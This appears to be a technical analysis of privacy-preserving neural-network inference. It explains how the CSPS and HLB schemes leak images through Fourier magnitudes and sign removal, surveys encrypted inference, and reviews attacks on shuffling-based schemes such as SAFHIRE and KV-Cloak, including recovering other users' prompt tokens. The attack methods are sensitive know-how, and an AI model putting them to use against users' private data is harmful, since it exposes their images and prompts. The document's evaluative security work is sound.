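An attacker can most simply use the magnitudes to recognise repeated queries. Averaging requires the user to send the same image several times, and Alam et al. acknowledge that an attacker might benefit from knowing which queries belong together. They suggest mixing these queries with others, including fake ones. The attacker can still group them, because copies of the same image have identical magnitudes, up to rounding error, and different images almost never do. Fake queries made of random noise would also stand out, since photographs have most of their strength in the broad stripes and noise is equally strong in all of them.

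The third party can also check whether the user has sent a particular picture. It prepares its own copy in the same way, computes the magnitudes and looks for a match. Similar images have similar magnitudes, so a server operator processing images from a fixed security camera could probably tell when the scene changes. The magnitude at frequency zero is the sum of the pixel values, which reveals the average brightness of each colour channel unless the user subtracts that average first.

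The leak is hard to remove because it comes from the same projection that makes unbinding exact. Without the projection, the secret would multiply each magnitude by a random factor and so partly hide it, but unbinding would again amplify errors at the frequencies where the secret is weak. The third party could still average out the random factors over repeated queries.

### Rebuilding images from their magnitudes

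Whether the third party can see the picture depends on how well it can guess the missing phases. Uelwer, Hoffmann and Harmeling (2021) illustrate why this is hard in *Non-Iterative Phase Retrieval With Cascaded Neural Networks*. They gave one copy of an image random phases and another copy random magnitudes. The copy with random phases was unrecognisable, while the other only had some cloudy patches. CSPS also replaces the phases with random ones, so it hides the information that matters most for recognising the image.

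Recovering an image from its Fourier magnitudes, called phase retrieval, is an old problem in X-ray crystallography and astronomy, where instruments often record only magnitudes. Some ambiguity always remains, so an attacker might confuse a 6 with a 9. *DDRM-PR* (2025) explains that shifting an image within its frame, rotating it by 180 degrees or reversing all its signs leaves the magnitudes unchanged.

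Apart from these ambiguities, the magnitudes generally determine an image if it has a border of zeros wide enough to roughly double its width and height. The border adds magnitudes without adding unknown pixels, which is called oversampling. CSPS images have no such border. Uelwer, Konietzny and Harmeling (2022), in *Optimizing Intermediate Representations of Generative Models for Phase Retrieval*, note that without one there are only about half as many distinct magnitudes as pixels, so many different images fit the same data. To choose between them, the attacker has to know what the images usually look like, which in practice means having samples of the same kind.

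MNIST digits are easy to recover when a third party has samples to train on. The 2021 network of Uelwer and colleagues reconstructed them from magnitudes without oversampling, with an average structural similarity of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect copy. Once trained, the network needs only one pass per image, so a third party could apply it to every query. Uelwer, Oberstraß and Harmeling (2019), in *Phase Retrieval Using Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, had reached 0.99 with a slower method that generates an image and adjusts it until its magnitudes match. MNIST is an easy case partly because the digits have black margins, which act as a narrow border of zeros.

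Photographs are harder. The 2019 method scored 0.76 on 64 × 64 pictures of celebrities' faces, treating each colour channel separately, as CSPS does. It failed on CIFAR-10, possibly because those pictures are too varied. The 2022 method of Uelwer and colleagues scored 0.72 on the celebrity faces and still performed poorly at higher resolutions.

Han and Wang (2026), in *FANO*, reconstruct larger faces by searching for a matching image with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. They tested it on 100 photographs of faces at 256 × 256 pixels, using exact magnitudes without oversampling, which is what a CSPS third party has. After about 300 seconds per image, the average perceptual distance from the original (LPIPS, where 0 means identical) was 0.26. An earlier diffusion method took longer and only reached about 0.45, and the classical algorithm failed completely.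 The attack would need no training on CSPS data, since the face model is publicly available. However, Han and Wang appear to count the best of four attempts per face, and an attacker without the original would have to guess which attempt that is.

They did not report the same test on more varied photographs. With oversampling and some added noise, Han and Wang reached a distance of 0.19 on faces but a worse 0.39 on ImageNet, so varied images are much harder to reconstruct even when the attacker has more magnitudes. *FlowFPR* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) still describes recovering natural colour images as challenging. A user who sends mixed photographs like those in CIFAR-10 is therefore probably safe from reconstruction for now, though not from having queries linked or classes guessed. A user who sends portraits should assume that the third party can recover a recognisable face.

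## A new binding operation in 2024, and other private inference methods by 2026

At NeurIPS 2024, Alam and colleagues presented Hadamard-derived linear binding (HLB), a replacement for the convolution in CSPS. HLB is simpler than convolution and more accurate on all five datasets, but its definition implies that it hides images much less well.

### From convolution to multiplication

The derivation starts by replacing the Fourier transform with the Hadamard transform, which uses patterns of 1 and −1 instead of waves. For a list of two numbers, the transform gives their sum and their difference, so (5, 3) becomes (8, 2). Applying it again gives (10, 6), twice the original, so the transform is its own inverse apart from a constant factor. It needs only additions and subtractions, so it avoids the numerical problems that the irrational numbers in a Fourier transform can cause.

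Binding with this transform would mean transforming the image and the secret, multiplying the results entry by entry, and transforming back. Alam and colleagues add one more transform to each input beforehand and another to the result afterwards. The transforms then cancel in pairs, which leaves

binding: *zⱼ* = *xⱼ* · *sⱼ*  and  unbinding: *xⱼ* = *zⱼ* / *sⱼ*.

The user multiplies each pixel by its own secret number and later divides each number in the third party's output by the same secret number. For *n* pixels this takes about *n* steps, compared with *n* log *n* for convolution.

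Dividing by a secret number close to zero would amplify errors, so HLB keeps the secret away from zero. For each pixel, the user picks +μ or −μ at random, where μ is a constant, and adds normally distributed noise with variance 1/*d*, where *d* is the length of the list. If *d* is the 1,024 pixels of one CIFAR-10 colour channel, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Alam et al. do not give the value of μ for CSPS, but use 1 and 0.5 elsewhere.

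### Accuracy

Alam et al. changed only the binding and kept the 2022 architecture and training procedure. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.21% to 83.81%, and on Mini-ImageNet from 40.99% to 59.48%. The table gives the differences in percentage points from the original CSPS and from the 2022 network trained without secrets.

| Dataset | Accuracy with HLB | Change from convolution | Change from the network without secrets |
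|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.73% | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| SVHN | 94.53% | +6.09 | +0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.81% | +5.60 | +0.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.82% | +9.98 | −3.77 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 59.48% | +18.49 | +3.75 |

Except on CIFAR-100, the secrets no longer seem to reduce accuracy noticeably. This makes offloading more worthwhile, because one query per image is usually enough with HLB, while convolution needed up to ten to recover most of the lost accuracy. The gain on Mini-ImageNet may have come from the random secrets preventing overfitting, as the random distortions that engineers often add to training images do. It cannot have come from added information, because scrambling an image adds none.

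The high accuracy is less surprising given how easily a neural network can undo a change of sign. For any number *z*,

|*z*| = ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*),

so two filters and an addition are enough to remove it. The backbone could recover nearly the whole plain image in its first few layers, and anything the backbone can compute, the third party can compute too.

### Reading the pixels

The four-pixel image from the earlier example is (4, 0, 0, 2). Binding it with HLB and the secret (−1.02, 0.97, 1.04, 0.98) gives (−4.08, 0, 0, 1.96). Dropping the minus sign gives (4.08, 0, 0, 1.96), which is within 2% of the original at every pixel.

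Pixel brightness normally isn't negative, so the third party can drop the signs of any bound image and see the picture, with noise of about 3% on each pixel if μ is 1 and 6% if μ is 0.5. It doesn't need to know μ, because μ only makes the whole picture lighter or darker.

The signs also reveal most of the secret. If a bound pixel is negative, the secret number at that position must be negative, because brightness can't be. With these signs, the third party can unbind its own output almost as well as the user can, so the answer is poorly protected as well as the image. Black pixels reveal nothing about the secret, because zero times any number is zero, but this also means that a black background stays black after binding.

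The attack on InstaHide removed random sign flips in the same way. InstaHide blended several pictures together first, whereas HLB leaves each pixel in place and doesn't mix it with others. Convolution protects images better here too. It leaks the Fourier magnitudes, but rebuilding a varied photograph from those is still difficult.

This argument relies on the definitions in the 2024 paper, not on its code, which may rescale the pixels before binding them. Many image classifiers first subtract the average brightness, which makes dark pixels negative. Without the signs, the third party would then see how far each pixel is from the average, but not whether it is brighter or darker. It could still see most outlines, and could probably work out many of the missing signs because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness.

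Alam et al. also tested two older bindings that multiply pixel by pixel, both versions of Multiply-Add-Permute (MAP). One multiplies only by 1 or −1, so if the original pixels are non-negative, dropping the signs from the bound image restores it perfectly. The other draws numbers uniformly between −1 and 1, which adds heavy noise, but averaging the absolute values of neighbouring pixels would still give a blurred picture. On every dataset except MNIST, the two most accurate bindings were HLB and multiplication by 1 or −1. These two also change the size of a pixel least, so at least some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from hiding less of the image.

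### The clustering test

Alam et al. repeated the 2022 clustering test with four algorithms, since better accuracy would be no use if the scheme leaked more. On SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, every ARI score for HLB was within 0.07 percentage points of zero. They concluded that HLB had improved both security and accuracy.

MNIST was the exception. The highest score on its outputs was 1.51% with convolution, 18.44% with HLB and 42.43% with MAP (the paper does not say which version). Alam et al. call MNIST "routinely degenerate" and describe the result as a reminder that the security of CSPS is "heuristic, not guaranteed".

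The scores near zero are weak evidence, because clustering can miss a picture that is in plain view. The k-means algorithm, for example, groups images by the distance between them. If every pixel has an independent random sign and μ is 1, the expected squared distance between two bound images is very nearly

‖*x*‖² + ‖*y*‖²,

where ‖*x*‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values of the first image and ‖*y*‖² that of the second. This depends on how bright the images are but not on whether they look alike. Two bound copies of the same photograph are as far apart, on average, as bound copies of two unrelated photographs of the same brightness. Taking absolute values first would restore the similarities, and k-means should then do about as well as it does on plain pixels.

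Alam et al. did not repeat the most successful attack of 2022, the classifier trained on bound images, in the main paper or its appendices. That attack would probably work much better against HLB, since the classifier could learn to discard the signs in its first layers.

### Encrypted inference

Homomorphic encryption has meanwhile become much faster and more accurate. The encrypted networks of 2018 had only a few layers and got about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images wrong. Newer systems refresh the ciphertexts during the computation, which is called bootstrapping, so the network can have any number of layers. They also train with ordinary activation functions and replace these with close polynomial approximations only for running on encrypted data.

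Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2025), in *FHEON*, trace the progress of private inference on ordinary processors. A 2022 system by Lee and colleagues was 91.31% accurate on CIFAR-10 but needed 2,271 seconds per image and over 512 gigabytes of memory. By 2024, a system by Rovida and colleagues achieved similar accuracy in 260 seconds with 15.1 gigabytes. FHEON takes 403 seconds on a consumer processor and is 92.2% accurate.

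Specialised hardware has made a larger difference. In *NPUFHE*, Changke, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified an encrypted CIFAR-10 image in 9.87 seconds on one Ascend 910B4, a Huawei chip built for ordinary AI work, compared with 811 seconds on a single processor core. The network, a 20-layer ResNet, was 92.21% accurate on encrypted images and 92.41% on plain ones. It used a degree-59 polynomial as its activation function, and each image required 19 rounds of bootstrapping.

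This is much more accurate than CSPS with either binding, mostly because the underlying network is better. It is also roughly 13,000 times slower than the 2022 scheme, which took 0.76 milliseconds per image on different hardware. That ratio has the same flaw as the comparison with Delphi. With a 20-millisecond round trip, a user with a single image would wait about 470 times as long for the encrypted answer as for the 2022 scheme's answer.

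Graphics processors have narrowed the gap further. *WHET* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives 472 milliseconds for an encrypted 20-layer ResNet on an Nvidia B200, based on a system called Theodosian. That is about 23 times as long as a CSPS user would wait, not counting the extra time to send ciphertexts, which are far larger than bound images. Kim and colleagues estimate 29 to 39 milliseconds for their own proposed chip, depending on the version of the network and the chip's memory. They also mention that Intel has sent a 197-square-millimetre chip for encrypted computing to be manufactured, and that Apple already uses homomorphic encryption in a visual search service.

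Encrypted inference has also reached full-size ImageNet pictures, which CSPS never did. In *FEnc²* (Ran, Gong and colleagues, 2026), an 18-layer ResNet took 240 seconds per image on a graphics processor and 442 seconds on an ordinary processor. Both figures are averages over batches of 16, so a full batch on the graphics processor takes more than an hour. (The paper lists an additional 191 seconds for bootstrapping, but states elsewhere that its timings include this step.) Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the pictures, since one colour channel has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels and a typical ciphertext holds only 32,768 numbers. According to Kim and colleagues, Orion, a widely used framework for encrypted networks, needs hundreds of gigabytes for the encoded weights at this scale.

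Encryption has two drawbacks for CSPS's intended users. In NPUFHE, FHEON and FEnc², as in CryptoNets, the server can read the network's weights, which may reveal the task. A user who owns the model could limit this by running the last layers locally, as in CSPS. The user's device also has to generate special keys for the server. In one of Changke and colleagues' bootstrapping tests, these keys took up 10.5 gigabytes even when compressed, which is a lot for a battery-powered camera, although the user can reuse them for later images.

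### Hiding data by shuffling

Some recent schemes avoid part of the computation that encryption requires by shuffling numbers into a secret order. Biswas, Chartier and colleagues (2025) proposed one, called SAFHIRE, in *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. The server computes each linear layer on encrypted data and returns the result to the user, who decrypts it, applies ReLU, encrypts it again and sends it back. This avoids bootstrapping, which takes 63 to 82% of the time in Orion, and makes SAFHIRE up to 7.6 times faster. However, the user could work out the server's weights from the decrypted layer outputs, so the server shuffles every output except the last before returning it. Shuffling doesn't interfere with ReLU, which is applied to each number separately.

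Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, showed that this shuffling does not keep the model confidential. It changes the order of the numbers but not their values. Encryption adds noise, but the noise must be small enough for the user to decrypt correctly, so the user can also remove it by rounding. With 5,712 queries, Kim and Lee recovered sorted lists of the weights, without error, for all 21 linear layers of a 20-layer ResNet. Enough noise to stop the attack would also make the network useless. The attack affects only the server's model, and the user's images remain encrypted.

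Biswas and colleagues accept that a user can learn a shuffled version of each layer's weights, or a histogram of them, but maintain that reconstructing the model is practically impossible. Kim and Lee reply that the sorted weights are enough to identify a model, trace it back to the model it came from, and help an attacker copy it. They also reject Biswas and colleagues' use of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal, to support the shuffling. Differential privacy limits how well someone can tell two inputs apart when the model stays the same, whereas the model's confidentiality depends on how well someone can tell two models apart.

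Shuffling has also failed to protect users' data. To avoid repeating work, a server running a language model stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) of a prompt. KV-Cloak disguises these results with secret transformations and a fresh shuffle for each block of tokens. Its designers argued that there were too many possible orders for an attacker to try. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, found that for certain inputs most of the possible orders look identical, which let them recover the other secrets. Because KV-Cloak reuses those secrets, they could then read other users' data. In tests with 3,000 real prompts, they recovered all the tokens in each block, though not their order, and a language model could then reconstruct most of the meaning. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability.

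CSPS draws a new secret for every query, so an attacker cannot reuse a secret from an earlier query. But a more general point from Yi and colleagues does apply to CSPS: "uniform, unpredictable sampling does not remove an invariant of the sampled operation". However random the secret is, convolution with a unit-magnitude secret preserves an image's Fourier magnitudes, and HLB approximately preserves the magnitudes of its pixel values.

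Yi and colleagues propose replacing KV-Cloak with ordinary encryption, which works for data that the server only has to store. It would not work for CSPS, because the third party has to compute on the data it receives.

### AloePri

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AloePri, a newer method from ByteDance and Nanjing University that disguises a large language model along with the user's data. The user draws a secret permutation of the model's vocabulary, so that each token stands for another, and rearranges the weights to match. The user also applies further matrices and random noise to the weights throughout the model, which makes the permutation harder to find, and then uploads the altered model to the server. To ask a question, the user replaces each token of the prompt according to the permutation, then reverses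 the replacement in the reply.

In CSPS, the backbone has to work with a different secret each time, which made it less accurate when convolution was used. AloePri adjusts the weights to one secret in advance, so the changes to the data and to the model largely cancel. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, Lin and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of 0 to 3.5% and about the same speed as without protection. They mention a cryptographic system that takes about eight minutes to produce one token with a model about a hundredth the size.

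Lin and colleagues tested AloePri against several known attacks, which recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. Several earlier methods that disguise only the data lost more than 30% in accuracy and still let attackers recover over half the tokens. Lin and colleagues also proved upper limits on how much information AloePri leaks, which Alam and colleagues did not do for CSPS.

The main reason for caution is that AloePri reuses the same secret, since changing it for every prompt would mean altering and uploading the whole model each time, which is impractical. The server can therefore count how often each disguised token appears and compare the counts with ordinary language, as codebreakers do with simple substitution ciphers. Lin and colleagues include this kind of attack in their threat model. Their results are encouraging, but like the first results for CSPS, they come from the method's own designers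 and are based on attacks that already existed.
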